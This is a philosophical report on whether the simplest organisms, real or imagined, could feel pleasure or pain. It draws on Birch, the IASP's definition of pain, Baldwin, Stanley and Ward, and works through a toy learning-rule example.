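# Whether the simplest organisms could feel pleasure and pain

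## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Philosophers and biologists have long asked how simple a living thing can be and still feel pleasure or pain. The most extreme version of the question is whether an organism with no built-in tendency to respond to anything in any particular way could, if it were conscious, feel either one. Nobody has observed the first feeling, either in the history of life or in the development of an individual organism, and the feelings that adult humans know may be poor guides to it.

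An amoeba is a single cell without nerves that creeps by pushing out lobes of its own substance. When a little acetic acid drifts against one side of an amoeba, that side contracts and the cell flows off in another direction. The question is whether the amoeba only withdraws or whether something also feels bad to it. The movement alone cannot settle this. An amoeba also draws back from sugar solution, distilled water, and generally any water that differs from what it is used to, so its withdrawal does not even show that the acid is harming it, let alone causing it pain. The movement does show a structural tendency, which is a disposition built into an organism's body to respond in a particular way to a particular condition.

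### Conscious, feeling, and feeling what?

People who ask whether an amoeba can feel usually combine three questions: whether it is conscious, whether any of its experiences feel good or bad, and whether it has both pleasure and pain or only one of them. Being conscious would not imply that its experiences feel good or bad, and having pleasure or pain would not imply having both.

Consciousness here means having any experience at all. In *The Edge of Sentience*, a book on how to treat beings whose capacity to feel is in doubt, Birch (2024) compares a thrown ball with the child who chases it. Physics describes the ball's path, but the ball experiences nothing as it flies. The child experiences sounds, colours, bodily sensations and perhaps delight. Following the philosopher Herbert Feigl, Birch distinguishes raw feeling from human-level intelligence and from having a lasting self, and argues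 that the idea of raw feeling implies neither of the others. An amoeba's lack of intelligence therefore doesn't prove that it has no experience, although raw feeling may turn out never to occur in nature without some degree of the other two.

Consciousness is usually explained as there being "something it's like" to be a creature, an idea that comes from Thomas Nagel's essay on bats. Birch concedes that this is hardly a definition. It points at a puzzle, and any richer definition assumes things that some researchers reject, such as that experience is something beyond the physical workings of a brain.

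The valence of a state is its good or bad side. An experience of burning has felt valence because it feels bad. Functional valence is only the part a state plays in steering behaviour. Whatever chemical change turns the amoeba away from acid has negative functional valence, whether or not the amoeba feels anything. In this report, sentience means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, and hedonic experience means pleasure, pain and any other experience with felt valence. Some writers call a creature sentient if it has any experience at all, and much of the apparent disagreement about simple animals comes from this difference in usage.

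This report uses the term valence because words like fear, hunger and grief fit human life and may fit little else. The psychologist James Russell asked people to sort twenty-eight emotion words by similarity, and the words fell roughly into a circle with two axes. Valence ran from misery to pleasure, and arousal ran from sleepiness to high excitement. Birch argues that dimensions this general are more likely than any particular emotion to apply to creatures very unlike us. That seems reasonable but uncertain, since Russell's evidence came from human vocabulary.

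An organism might be able to feel only one of pleasure and pain. This possibility is easy to overlook because people tend to picture the two as ends of one scale with a neutral point in the middle, which suggests that a creature that can feel one can presumably feel the other. Schopenhauer thought pleasure was only the relief of suffering. On his view, an organism would first feel pain, and the best it could feel would be relief. In some research, people also report feeling pleasure and suffering at the same time. If those reports are accurate, pleasure and pain may be separate capacities, and one could have appeared long before the other.

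### Nociception and felt pain

Nociception is the detection of harmful stimuli and the response to them. In animals with nervous systems, it begins in specialised cells. *Nociception versus Pain*, from the University of California, San Francisco, gives as examples some of the sensory neurons that serve the body and face. An amoeba has no neurons, so it can be said to have nociception only in the broad sense that it detects and avoids some things that damage it.

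The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) defines pain as an "unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" associated with actual or potential tissue damage, or resembling the experience associated with such damage. IASP adds in its notes that pain and nociception are different phenomena, and that pain cannot be inferred from activity in sensory neurons alone.

Doctors meet the difference in their patients. Cohen, Weisman and Quintner, in *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, discuss the person who claims to be in pain when an observer can find neither tissue damage nor nociception to go with it. Both of them can be right. Cohen and colleagues count this as a paradox in the official definition, because the definition connects pain with damage and then permits pain where the connection fails. Whatever becomes of the definition,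 the patient is an example of felt pain without any nociception that an examiner can find. (An examiner may of course miss some.)

An amoeba with detection and response but no feeling would be the reverse of the patient with unexplained pain, who has the feeling without the detection. IASP's warning about sensory neurons allows for this possibility, but neither it nor the patient provides an example. The patient's case does show that feeling and detection are separate things to look for, and that finding one is not the same as finding the other.

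An amoeba's inability to describe pain also doesn't settle whether it feels any. According to UCSF, a central change in the 2020 version of the definition was to remove wording that had made pain depend on a person's ability to describe it. Newborn babies and animals can therefore count as being in pain if they have the experience. According to a note in the same definition, individuals learn the concept of pain over their lives, but a creature could presumably hurt without having that concept.

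The word "pain" may imply more than a very simple organism could feel. Human pain has a sensory part, which locates it in a tooth or a toe, and an affective part, which makes it awful. Birch describes how the affective part might occur without the sensory part. Some people with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, report a feeling of impending doom that has no particular location in the body. Sharks appear to have nociceptors only in the head, though Birch admits the evidence is limited, and he speculates that a serious wound might feel to a shark rather as sepsis feels to us. A simple organism, if it felt anything, might have only this sense of things going badly, without a location. In the sections that follow, "pain" includes such a state.

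### Four accounts of pleasure and pain

People can agree that a burn feels bad but disagree about what its feeling bad consists in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this disagreement is old. Aristotle connected pleasure with activity, Augustine held that it requires an act of the will, and many modern philosophers tended to treat it as a simple feeling that nobody can describe further. Four accounts matter for the simplest organisms.

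The simplest theory treats pleasure and pain as felt qualities. On this view, eating when hungry feels immediately pleasant, a burn feels immediately unpleasant, and these feelings can't be analyzed further. Critics reply that enjoying a milkshake and enjoying a game of chess do not seem to share any one quality.

A second account explains pleasure and pain by a creature's tendencies. The creature feels pleasure when it freely does what it tends to do, and pain when something hinders it. Aristotle anticipated this view when he rejected the idea that pleasure is a perceptible process and called it an unimpeded activity of the natural state (translated by Price, 2017, in *Two Lectures on Varieties of Pleasure in Plato and Aristotle*). An organism without tendencies is an obvious difficulty for this account, since it would have nothing to further or hinder.

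According to the philosopher Peter Carruthers, valence is a representation of value. On his view, food tastes good because the experience represents the food as good for the eater. This doesn't require concepts, just as a person can see a shade of blue without having a word for it. Because pleasure represents value, it can be mistaken, as when a poison tastes sweet.

The remaining account identifies pleasure with a kind of wanting. An experience is pleasant if the subject, while having it, wants it to continue for its own sake, and unpleasant if the subject wants it to stop. Henry Sidgwick held a version of this view in the nineteenth century, and Chris Heathwood has defended one recently. The usual objection is that we want an experience such as a warm bath to continue because it is pleasant, so the wanting can't be what makes it pleasant. Birch reports a closely related view, which Colin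 Klein, Manolo Martínez and others defend, that a pleasant experience contains a command, roughly "get more of this", where "this" refers to the experience itself. Commands may require less of an organism than desires do, so the two views could have different implications for very simple organisms.

These accounts also disagree about whether valence can exist unfelt. If valence is a felt quality, it cannot be unconscious, though unconscious states of a different kind could drive behaviour in the same way. On Carruthers's account valence can be unconscious, because a creature might represent food as good for it without any experience of doing so. The command view allows either answer, depending on what the command refers to. So two people may agree on every fact about the amoeba's chemistry, and agree that it feels nothing, yet dispute whether its avoidance of acid involves valence in the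 full sense or only something similar. The separate terms "felt valence" and "functional valence" keep this dispute from being mistaken for one about the facts.

### Experience with nothing good or bad in it

We can easily imagine consciousness without valence. Looking at a blank grey wall comes close, at least until boredom sets in. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have speculated that the earliest animals' nerve nets may have produced a contentless raw feeling, which Birch likens to the static on a television screen. Such an animal would have experiences, but none would be welcome or unwelcome to it.

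Being able to conceive of the creature full of static does not show that it could exist. Experience may have arisen in evolution because it signalled to animals how well or badly they were doing. Or every experience may be at least slightly good or bad, even that of looking at the grey wall. If either is true, no such creature has ever lived. Neither is established, and until one is, an argument that an organism is conscious does not show that it can suffer. Biopsychism is the view that all living things, including single cells, are conscious. Even if this is true of the amoeba, a biopsychist must still show that acid feels bad to it. Suffering is hardest to establish for an organism with no tendencies, because it lacks the dispositions that make it natural to say that things are going well or badly for the amoeba.

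### Two series, and what depends on them

We can look for the beginning of feeling in evolution, from the earliest cells to the animals now alive, and in individual development, from the fertilised egg to the adult. Both begin with a single cell and, in the human case, end with a being that certainly feels pain. Unless feeling is present from the start, it appears somewhere along the way, either suddenly or gradually.

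The two series offer very different kinds of evidence. The organisms that lived when feeling first evolved, if it did evolve, are long dead, so we cannot experiment on them. A living amoeba is a distant relative of theirs that has been evolving for as long as we have, so its behaviour is at best an indirect clue to theirs. A human foetus can be studied, though it cannot report what it feels. Its body also develops with structural tendencies that evolution has already produced, so its first feeling, whenever it comes, occurs in a creature quite unlike the first one on Earth that felt anything. A discovery about one series would not apply to the other without further argument.

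Where feeling begins affects who is a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally for their own sake. Birch uses two imaginary drugs to show why valence (how good or bad a feeling is) matters. One turns agony into equally intense pleasure. The other makes the patient drowsy but leaves the agony just as bad. The first would transform medicine, while the second would have a minor place in it at most, so we care mainly about how bad pain feels, not how stirred up the sufferer is.

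Moral philosophers of quite different schools treat felt valence as central. For the utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, goodness consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. Christine Korsgaard, who works in the tradition of Kant, holds that animals value things, in the sense that obligates us, by having experiences that feel good or bad. Martha Nussbaum holds that we owe justice to creatures that strive with some felt sense of good and bad. Birch emphasizes this convergence, which is impressive, but these three theories don't cover all of ethics, and he grants that Kant himself would have rejected all three. People who value life as such may also think that an unfeeling cell deserves some respect.

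Still, if felt valence does matter in this way, the stakes are rather large, because a drop of pond water can hold a great many single-celled organisms, any of which might feel something as it withdraws or pursues. Birch responds to such uncertainty with a framework for taking precautions before the question is settled. The answer matters a great deal on Nussbaum's view. She allows that a plant can be thwarted, as when a wall blocks the light it grows towards, but she denies that anyone can wrong the plant by building the wall, because the plant has no point of view from which the shade is unpleasant.

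## An imagined organism with no built-in tendencies

The imagined organism is small, lives in a pond and has no built-in tendency to approach food, draw back from acid or turn towards light. If we assume that it is also conscious, could any of its experiences feel good or bad to it?

Whether the imagined organism could feel pleasure and pain depends on what it lacks. "No special structural tendencies" could mean any of three things.

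The creature may lack specific reflexes but still have a general drive to keep itself going. For example, it might have no fixed response to acid or light, but move more when it is short of energy and settle when it has plenty. *Development and Purpose* (1927), a book on mental development, treats reflex action as only one kind of inherited behaviour, alongside "inherent structural activity", and uses the word equilibration for the effect of an organism's own state on its actions. A creature without reflexes could have both of these. McDougall, in *An Introduction to Social Psychology*, claimed that a single theory of action covers every kind of effort, from a microscopic animal's pursuit of food to moral choice. Such a theory would need something like a general drive to cover the simplest animals, though it is disputed whether the microscopic animal makes an effort or merely moves.

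The creature may instead lack specialised organs, having a uniform body with no nerves, muscles or mouth. Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher of evolution, began his account of learning with uniform tissue that could contract. An amoeba is fairly close to this, and it withdraws from acid, so a creature without such organs can still have tendencies.

On the strictest reading, the organism has no tendencies at all, so nothing about its body makes one response more likely than another, whatever happens to it.

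For short, call these the driven organism, the uniform organism and the blank organism.

### Whether a blank organism could be alive

Every physical object has some tendencies. Even a stone tends to warm up in the sun and to crack under a hammer. Saying that the imagined organism has no built-in tendencies must therefore mean that it has none that favour one outcome for it over another, such as staying fed over starving.

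Even so, it is hard to see how such an organism could live. The American psychologist James Mark Baldwin raised this objection in *Mental Development in the Child and the Race* (first published in 1895) against earlier writers who had described an organism that starts with "no native tendency to any kind of movement". Such an organism, he argued, would have no preference for its food or its oxygen, although it could not live without them. Anyone who describes the beginning of life has to start with some living process, if only nutrition, and in Baldwin's view also with movements that serve that process.

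Baldwin's argument is stronger for nutrition than for movement. A cell that takes in sugar and keeps out salt is responding in particular ways to particular conditions, and a cell that did nothing of the kind would soon die. But a yeast cell feeds without swimming. Baldwin would reply that creatures fixed in one place still expand towards some things and contract away from others. Many of them do, but that doesn't follow from their being alive. His argument shows that a living thing needs tendencies inside its body, but not that those tendencies must appear in how it moves.

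Random movement would not make an organism with no built-in tendencies possible either. The Danish philosopher Harald Høffding, whom Baldwin quotes, pointed out that an organism can move spontaneously only because it continually takes in material and uses it up. "Absolute spontaneity," he wrote, "would be a consumption of one's own fat." Even an organism that moved regardless of its surroundings would need a body that turned food into motion.

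A dried seed can lie for years without responding to much, but it is not a blank organism, because it has a disposition to sprout when watered, even if nothing has triggered it yet. The random mover is probably the closest a living thing could come to the blank organism. Its inner chemistry feeds and repairs it, but its outward movements are unrelated to its circumstances. Baldwin doubted that any such creature had existed. He thought that if any had, competitors that kept hold of what was good for them would have replaced it.

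So the blank organism probably could not exist as a living thing, but imagining it still helps to distinguish theories of pleasure that require tendencies from those that do not.

### The four accounts applied

The table gives the verdict of each account of pleasure and pain on each organism, assuming throughout that the organism is conscious.

| What pleasure and pain are | Blank organism | Driven organism | Uniform organism |
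|---|---|---|---|
| Bare felt qualities | Possible, with no reason to expect them | Possible, with no reason to expect them | Possible, with no reason to expect them |
| Tendencies furthered or hindered | Impossible | Possible; one general drive may be enough | Possible if it has tendencies, as an amoeba does |
| Representations of value | Impossible | Possible if some inner state tracks how it is doing | Possible on the same condition |
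| Wanting an experience to go on or stop, or a command to that effect | Impossible if wanting is a disposition; doubtful for commands | Doubtful for wanting; possible for commands | Depends on which tendencies it has |

If pleasure is just a felt quality, its nature has no connection with what a body is disposed to do. A complete description of the body therefore doesn't settle whether the organism feels pleasure or pain. An organism with no built-in tendencies could be in bliss or in agony and behave the same way in both cases. This is possible, though we have no reason to expect it.

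Many people who hold the felt-quality account also believe that pleasure attracts whoever feels it, which is a problem for the account because being attracted to something is a tendency. On the simple picture of pleasure described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the felt quality is obviously good in itself and therefore attractive to whoever feels it. The later version of the entry, *Pleasure* (2005), adds that pleasure also makes other things attractive, "all else that appears aglow in its light". If pleasure must attract, a blank organism that felt pleasure would no longer be blank. A defender of the account must say either that the blank organism cannot feel pleasure or that pleasure attracts only creatures built to be attracted.

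The second choice allows strange cases, such as a blank organism that is in agony but has no inclination even to want the agony to stop. A paralysed person in pain cannot pull away, but still wants the pain to stop. It is hard to say why the organism's state should count as agony, though a defender can answer that it hurts and that nobody can explain hurting any further.

If the imagined organism felt pleasure whenever its body reached a certain temperature, it would have a built-in tendency to feel pleasure at that temperature. So if tendencies to feel count as well as tendencies to move, the organism could feel only pleasures that have no regular connection to the state of its body.

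The tendency account gives the clearest result, that the blank organism can have neither pleasure nor pain, because it has no tendencies that could be furthered or obstructed. Whether something is an obstacle also depends on how a creature is built. Baldwin mentions that some species of mussel withdraw when a shadow falls on them, some when light does, and some at either, so shade is not in itself a help or a hindrance.

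A single general drive to keep itself going might be enough for the driven organism to feel pleasure and pain. Finding food would help it keep going, and running out of food would hinder it. With only one drive, it would presumably have only one kind of pleasure and one kind of pain, a general sense of things going well or badly. The drive alone would not guarantee these feelings, since Nussbaum's shaded plant also meets an obstacle, presumably without feeling it. The driven organism is a candidate for pleasure and pain because it is also assumed to be conscious.

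On Carruthers's account, pleasure represents something as good for the creature. *Pleasure and Desire*, a Brains Blog post that takes a similar line, says more specifically that desires involve some degree of pleasure or displeasure and represent, correctly or incorrectly, the adaptive value of a creature's options. A thermometer indicates temperature only because its mercury is disposed to rise with heat. Nothing in the blank organism is disposed to vary with what benefits it, so it cannot represent the value of its options. Being torn apart might still be bad for the blank organism, but nothing in the organism would represent that.

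The driven organism at least has a state that could count as a representation. Its energy level rises and falls, and its movements depend on that level. It could also be mistaken, if some chemical set off its energy detector without providing energy. Philosophers disagree about whether this is enough for representation. Tree rings vary with rainfall, but few people would say that they represent rain to the tree. The organism's energy level is closer to the usual examples of representation because it controls what the organism does next.

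The remaining account, Heathwood's, identifies pleasure with wanting an experience to continue. If a want is a disposition to keep something going, the blank organism has no wants. The driven organism has something like a want, but it concerns the organism's energy, while Heathwood's account requires a want about the experience itself. A command may require less than a want, since "more of this" might be only a signal that the rest of the body acts on. But nothing in the blank organism is disposed to act on such a signal, so it is doubtful that the signal would be a command.

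In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Smithies reverses this account by explaining desire in terms of pleasure. He holds that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure in it when you imagine it. If he is right, a lack of desires doesn't rule out pleasure, and a creature with no imagination might enjoy things while desiring nothing. But this theory needs another account of what pleasure is, and for an organism with no built-in tendencies, the only one left is that pleasure is simply a felt quality.

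### Harmony and the organism without parts

All four accounts concern what pleasure is. One can also ask under what conditions it arises. The British idealist F. H. Bradley, whose writings on the subject include the article *On Pleasure, Pain, Desire and Volition* (1888), thought that these conditions reduce largely to harmony. His view could be combined with any of the four accounts, and it allows for pleasures with other sources.

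Harmony needs at least two things that can agree or clash. The epigraph of *Plato on Pain* (Wolfsdorf, 2020) is a line from the Hippocratic writings, according to which a human being who was a unity would never suffer pain. On this view, an organism with nothing in it that could conflict would never feel pain. It would not follow that the organism was in constant pleasure, because it would have nothing in it that could be in harmony either.

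On the harmony view, whether an organism can have harmony or discord depends on what has to harmonise. If it is tendencies, the blank organism can have neither, because it has no tendencies. If it is experiences, the blank organism might still have two at once, such as warmth and brightness, that fitted together or clashed. The uniform organism is not a unity in the Hippocratic sense, since one side of it may lie in acid while the other lies in clean water. The driven organism is the hardest case. It has only one drive, so if food runs short, the conflict is between that drive and the pond's food supply. Whether this counts as disharmony within the organism depends on whether the shortage sets one part of its experience against another, and the harmony view is not detailed enough to settle this.

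### The argument from learning

Spencer, Baldwin and the Scottish psychologist Alexander Bain approached pleasure differently, by asking how an organism could learn anything new. An organism that moves at random will sometimes do something useful, such as bumping into food. That helps it only once unless it can repeat the movement, and to do so it needs some way to tell the useful movement from the useless ones. The natural suggestion is that the useful movement stands out because it felt good.

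In Bain's version, as Baldwin describes it, the creature moves spontaneously until, by luck, one movement improves its situation and brings pleasure. Its memory of the pleasure becomes connected with its memory of the movement, so it repeats the movement when the same circumstances return. Spencer gave much the same account in bodily terms. A stimulus sends a diffuse discharge through the tissue and produces all sorts of movements. A lucky movement brings a larger flow of energy, which makes it easier for later discharges to pass through the channels that produced the movement. Bain thought both accounts needed "some force that clenches and confirms" the lucky accident, and he identified that force with pleasure and pain.

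Baldwin agreed that learning needs something of this kind, but he thought his predecessors were wrong about the source of the pleasure. If a single-celled animal feels better stretching upwards than flattening downwards, he argued, it is because stretching brings it into the sunlight, not because the stretch itself is pleasant. He made the same point about pain with a child who puts a finger into a candle flame and afterwards shrinks from the flame. He argued that the child has learned to avoid the burn, because it also shrinks when someone brings the candle to its finger. The older theory, that the child has learned to stop thrusting its finger forward, doesn't explain this, since the child made no forward movement in that case.

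So Baldwin reversed the order and began with an organism already susceptible to food, oxygen, warmth and light. These raise its vitality, and the extra vitality produces many varied movements. Some of the movements bring more of the same stimulus, which keeps the process going. He called this a circular reaction. He also thought that the first step, expanding towards what nourishes and contracting away from what harms, was a variation that natural selection had preserved, and that no individual had to learn it.

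If the sunlight has to matter to the animal before any movement can be rewarding, then the animal needs a tendency before it can start learning. To an organism with no built-in tendencies, food would be no different from anything else in the pond, and it might bump into food a thousand times with nothing to learn from it.

### A learner that need not feel

The argument from learning is that an organism needs a mark of success to learn, and therefore feels pleasure. An invented example can test this inference.

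Suppose an organism can stretch up or flatten down, and at first does each half the time. Light comes from above. Stretching into it raises the organism's energy, and flattening leaves the energy as it was. The organism's body follows one rule. Whenever energy rises just after a movement, the chance of that movement goes up by a tenth of the distance remaining to certainty. If *p* is the chance of stretching, each stretch replaces it with

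*p* + 0.1 × (1 − *p*).

The first stretch raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.55, and the second raises it to 0.595. After *n* stretches the chance of flattening is 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ, so the chance of stretching is about 0.83 after ten stretches and about 0.94 after twenty. The organism wastes many of its early movements on flattening, but on average it completes ten stretches in about fifteen movements.

To follow the rule, the body needs a short-lived trace of the movement it has just made, and a chemical that appears when energy rises and strengthens whatever carries the trace. The trace addresses a difficulty raised by Bain, who thought it a very large demand that a general rise in energy should somehow concentrate on the one movement that produced it. The demand is moderate, and the example meets it without any feeling. The useful movement comes to prevail because energy rose, whether or not the rise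 felt like anything.

Baldwin also objected that the older theory relies on a steady environment, and the example has the same weakness. Suppose night falls and stretching now lowers the organism's energy. The rule can only raise the chance of a movement, so the organism goes on stretching. A second rule can correct this by cutting a movement's chance by a tenth of its current value whenever energy falls afterwards. Five stretches in the dark then bring the chance of stretching from 0.83 to just under a half. Neither rule helps if the first stretch in the dark is fatal, which was the danger Baldwin had in mind.

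An organism could have either rule without the other. With only the first, it would have a functional counterpart of pleasure but none of pain, and with only the second, the reverse. How learning works gives no reason to think that the two rules appeared together or that either came first, although the psychologist Hiram Stanley argued that pain came first.

The example does assume one tendency, the rule itself, so an organism that follows it belongs with the driven organism rather than the blank one. The biologist George Romanes, who applied Darwin's ideas to animal minds, had denied that heredity could provide in advance for changes to its own machinery during an individual's life. Baldwin answered that heredity can pass on a method of changing. The rule is such a method, because an organism that inherits it can acquire a preference for stretching or flattening without inheriting that preference.

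### Whether the mark could be the pleasure

Functionalists will say that the example is misdescribed, because they hold that a mental state is defined by the role it plays. The organism's energy rises after things that are good for it, and the rise makes it repeat whatever led to them. Pleasure plays the same role in us, so on this view the rise in energy may simply be pleasure, and it would be a mistake to look for a further feeling.

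The most direct answer is that the role is too easy to fill. Anyone with dice and a notebook can follow the rule, rolling for each movement and writing down the new chance. The notebook would then contain a number that went up after successes and made the successful movement more likely. It would have functional valence, at least in a thin sense, but hardly anyone would conclude that the notebook, or the notebook together with the dice, felt pleased. (Programs that learn from reward do something similar on a far larger scale.)

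A functionalist can respond that pleasure must play a fuller role. Besides strengthening habits, human pleasure holds attention, enters into plans, competes with other pleasures and affects how people feel about whatever is nearby. If a state must do all of this to count as pleasure, neither the notebook nor the organism with two movements and one rule has any. The functionalist could instead require that the role be played in a body that can starve, which would exclude the notebook but not the organism. This requirement may be right, but it needs its own argument, because the rule works equally well in the notebook and the organism.

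The imagined organism is conscious by assumption, which helps the functionalist. If it has experiences, the rise in energy is the most likely thing in it to feel good. But the rise may not feel good, since many processes that regulate a conscious person's body are unfelt, such as insulin lowering blood sugar. The organism's energy signal could likewise guide all its learning while its experience remained entirely neutral.

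Baldwin saw this gap and was usually careful to write of the "organic analogue" of pleasure and pain. He came to the question of actual feeling through a problem raised by Romanes, who took selective reaction, the power to respond to some stimuli and not others, as the sign of mind. Romanes then found it in creatures so simple that he could not properly suppose they felt anything. He drew no line, and instead let words such as "feeling" gradually lose their meaning down the scale of life. Baldwin thought this left an awkward choice. Either pleasure and pain are as old as life, in which case they came before the selective reactions that were supposed to reveal them, or they are useless additions to a theory of adaptation that works without them.

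Baldwin avoided this problem by supposing that selective reaction, pleasure and pain were all present when life began. He thought this simpler than assuming that life began without consciousness and gained it a little later. It is only slightly simpler, since eyes and wings also came later than life, and biologists do not think it simpler to suppose that the first cells had them. When he discussed natural selection among the earliest organisms, Baldwin also admitted that the right reactions would be enough for an organism to survive "whether it were conscious or not". He thought that learning within a single lifetime was different, but the organism with the energy signal learns in this way and would do so whether or not it felt anything.

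## Whether the first feeling can be inferred from present feeling

Baldwin supposed that life began with both pleasure and pain. In the same year, 1895, another American psychologist, Hiram Stanley, argued in *Studies in the Evolutionary Psychology of Feeling* that the first conscious organism felt only pain. In 1886 he had held that both feelings were present from the start. He drew his evidence mostly from the feelings people have now, with some guesses about infants and animals, so his argument is a good test of whether the first feeling can be inferred from present ones.

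### Why Stanley thought pain came first

Stanley treated consciousness as a biological function and assumed that it appeared when an organism in danger needed it to survive. Awareness of an object alone would not have helped, just as a mirror gains nothing by reflecting what is in front of it. An organism under a heavy weight needs to move, and pain would make it move. He concluded that the first experience was a faint flash of pain, followed at once by an effort to get away.

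This pain would have been unlike almost any that people have. It would have had no location and no particular quality, such as burning or pricking, and the organism would not have known it was in pain. Once the organism had struggled out of trouble, both the pain and consciousness would have stopped. It would not have enjoyed any relief, which Stanley thought came later. He suggested that some organisms might have only three or four feelings in their whole lives.

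Stanley had other evidence, but usefulness alone does not favour pain over pleasure as the first feeling. A starving organism that has just touched food is also at a critical moment, and a flash of pleasure could save its life by keeping it feeding. An organism can respond usefully without feeling anything, as the invented learner with the energy signal did.

Stanley's main evidence was the range of feeling. A person who goes from extreme cold to extreme heat passes from pain through pleasure to pain again, with many gradations on the way. Stanley believed that simpler minds have fewer gradations, and that they lose the ones in the middle, where pain turns into pleasure and back. The simplest mind would have lost the whole middle, so it would feel the same bare pain in great heat as in great cold, and nothing at any temperature in between.

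Stanley also considered how people lose consciousness. Heat or cold that grows steadily worse causes agony and then unconsciousness, so pain is the last feeling before consciousness ends. He inferred that pain was also the first feeling when consciousness began.

Pleasure seemed to Stanley to belong mainly to senses that evolved late. We enjoy tastes, but the gut gives us colic and hardly any pleasure. Wild animals that are very hungry or afraid of interruption bolt their food without tasting it, and he thought the earliest animals ate this way.

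He also thought that bare feeling still occurs in people. When someone carries a bright lamp into a dark bedroom, the sleeper first feels discomfort, then sees light, and finally sees a lamp. People waking from an anaesthetic may have the same kind of undirected feeling, and he supposed that newborn infants have little else.

On this account, pleasure arose later, as a middle state between the pain of having too little of something and the pain of having too much.

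### What the shrinking range could end in

Stanley did not measure the range of feeling in any animal, and it is hard to see how he could have. Even if he was right that the range narrows as minds get simpler, it would not follow that pain is the last feeling left.

On an invented scale, a person's feeling about temperature might run from +4 in comfortable warmth to −12 in scalding heat or bitter cold. An ancestor's range could have been shorter in several ways.

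| Whose feeling | In comfortable warmth | In extreme heat or cold | Length of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person now | +4 | −12 | 16 |
| An ancestor with only pain | 0 | −12 | 12 |
| An ancestor with only pleasure | +4 | 0 | 4 |
| An ancestor with fainter feelings of both kinds | +0.04 | −0.12 | 0.16 |

If feelings were fainter the further back we trace the ancestors, we would eventually reach a creature that senses warmth and cold without finding either pleasant or painful. So the same shrinking range could end in pain, in pleasure or in neutral sensation. Stanley assumed that the range shrinks by losing its middle, where the pleasure is, so he assumed what he set out to show.

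People also lose consciousness without pain, as most do every night when they fall asleep. Stanley may have seen the difficulty. When he describes what a simple animal feels as it finds and eats food, he puts a "slight satiety pain" between the pleasure of the meal and the unconsciousness of sleep. Some animals may feel such a pain, but people often fall asleep contentedly after dinner. Even if pain were always the last feeling before unconsciousness, an individual need not lose its abilities in the reverse of the order in which they evolved. When an old building loses power, for example, the emergency lights stay on longest, though they may be the newest.

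The claim about late-evolved senses is doubtful too. Taste detects dissolved chemicals, and organisms could do that long before any of them had a tongue. The gut can also give pleasure, as when someone eats a meal after a long fast.

The example of the sleeper and the lamp is more interesting because readers can check the observation themselves. But someone who wakes to music may feel pleasure first. Similarly, Stanley describes a blindfolded man on a cold day who feels pleasure when the sun comes out and only afterwards feels warm. These examples support the view that feeling comes before perception, but not the view that pain comes before pleasure. They are also hard to verify. Stanley admitted that anyone alert enough to look for bare feeling is probably too alert to have it, so people must report it from memory after waking.

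Høffding and others used the same kind of evidence against the view that pain evolved first. When we touch a hot stove, we feel the contact before the pain, and experimenters had measured the delay. If feelings evolved in the order we now experience them, touch came before pain. Stanley replied that our remote ancestors felt only pain from hot things, and slowly developed the sense of touch to anticipate it. He argued that we feel touch first because we inherit the finished ability.

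That may be right, but it means that the present order of feelings can be the reverse of the original order. Since Stanley allows this for the stove, he cannot simply rely on the present order for the lamp. He could say that a sleeper has relapsed into a more primitive condition, while someone at a stove is usually awake and attentive. But a drowsy person's slowly working human brain is very different from the nervous system of an early animal.

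Stanley did not hold firmly to his claim that pain was the first feeling. In reply to the psychologist H. R. Marshall, he wrote that he laid "no great emphasis" on whether pain or pleasure came first, and that each implies the other. Earlier in the same chapter he had denied that either was essential to the other. If each does imply the other, the shrinking range cannot have ended in a creature that felt only pain, contrary to what he had said. He still held that the first experience was some kind of pleasure or pain, not a perception.

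### Whether feeling needs something to feel about

The British psychologist James Ward also disagreed with that claim. In his article on psychology for the *Encyclopædia Britannica*, he held that we feel pleasure or pain only after we become aware of a change in our sensations, thoughts or circumstances. So even in what he called "the simplest form of psychical life", the subject must have both feeling and something presented to it, with differences that it can distinguish.

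On this view, an organism could feel pain only by sensing something in particular, such as heat as distinct from coolness, and the heat would be what hurt.

Stanley answered that consciousness can change without any awareness of the change. Someone half asleep, for example, may have one experience after another without noticing a difference. Enjoying change itself is a special pleasure, the pleasure of novelty, but we also enjoy many things for their own sake. Besides, if the earliest experiences were isolated flashes, the organism had no previous experience to compare its pain with.

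This is a fair point against anyone who thinks the organism must make a comparison. But Ward could drop that claim and still say that the organism must sense the heat, whether or not it recognises that it was cooler a moment ago. He and Stanley would then disagree about whether the sensing has to be conscious. Suppose an organism detected heat unconsciously, and the only conscious result was pain. Its experience would contain nothing but pain, as Stanley says, even though something in the organism must distinguish heat from coolness, as Ward says.

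The feeling of doom in sepsis is perhaps the closest human example of bare feeling, but it seems to include the thought that something terrible is about to happen, which Stanley's first organism could not have had.

Ward's condition that feeling requires sensation is a further obstacle to the idea that an organism with no built-in tendencies could feel. A body can distinguish heat from coolness only if the two affect it differently in some regular way, and then it has at least a minimal tendency. But the condition does not imply that sensation requires feeling, so the first conscious organism might have sensed heat without being troubled by it. Observing adults at a hot stove cannot rule this out.

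### The argument against reading the beginning from the present

Stanley described the basic difficulty in his opening chapter. Psychologists cannot arrange minds in a series from the simplest to the most complex and examine each one, as anatomists can with hearts. A person can study a fish's body as easily as a human one but, on Stanley's view, can know an experience only by having it or something like it, and so "mind can be for us only what mind is in us". His example was a man trying to understand what a nursing mother feels. If the man cannot do that, he has little hope of understanding what an insect feels. Stanley concluded that a vast range of mental life will always be hidden from us, but in his next chapter he described the first feeling in the history of life, including its intensity.

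The first feeling is hard to infer partly because no one has access to other minds. But even complete knowledge of what people feel now would not be enough to determine what the first feeling was.

1. The feelings that people can examine from the inside are those of living humans, whose bodies and brains are the result of a very long evolution.
2. Evolution can change feelings. It can strengthen or weaken them, attach them to new causes, and add or remove whole kinds of feeling.
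3. So several different first feelings could each have led, through different changes, to the feelings that people have now.
4. If several different beginnings could have led to the same present, the present alone does not show which of them occurred.
5. Therefore the character of present feeling does not fix the character of the first feeling.

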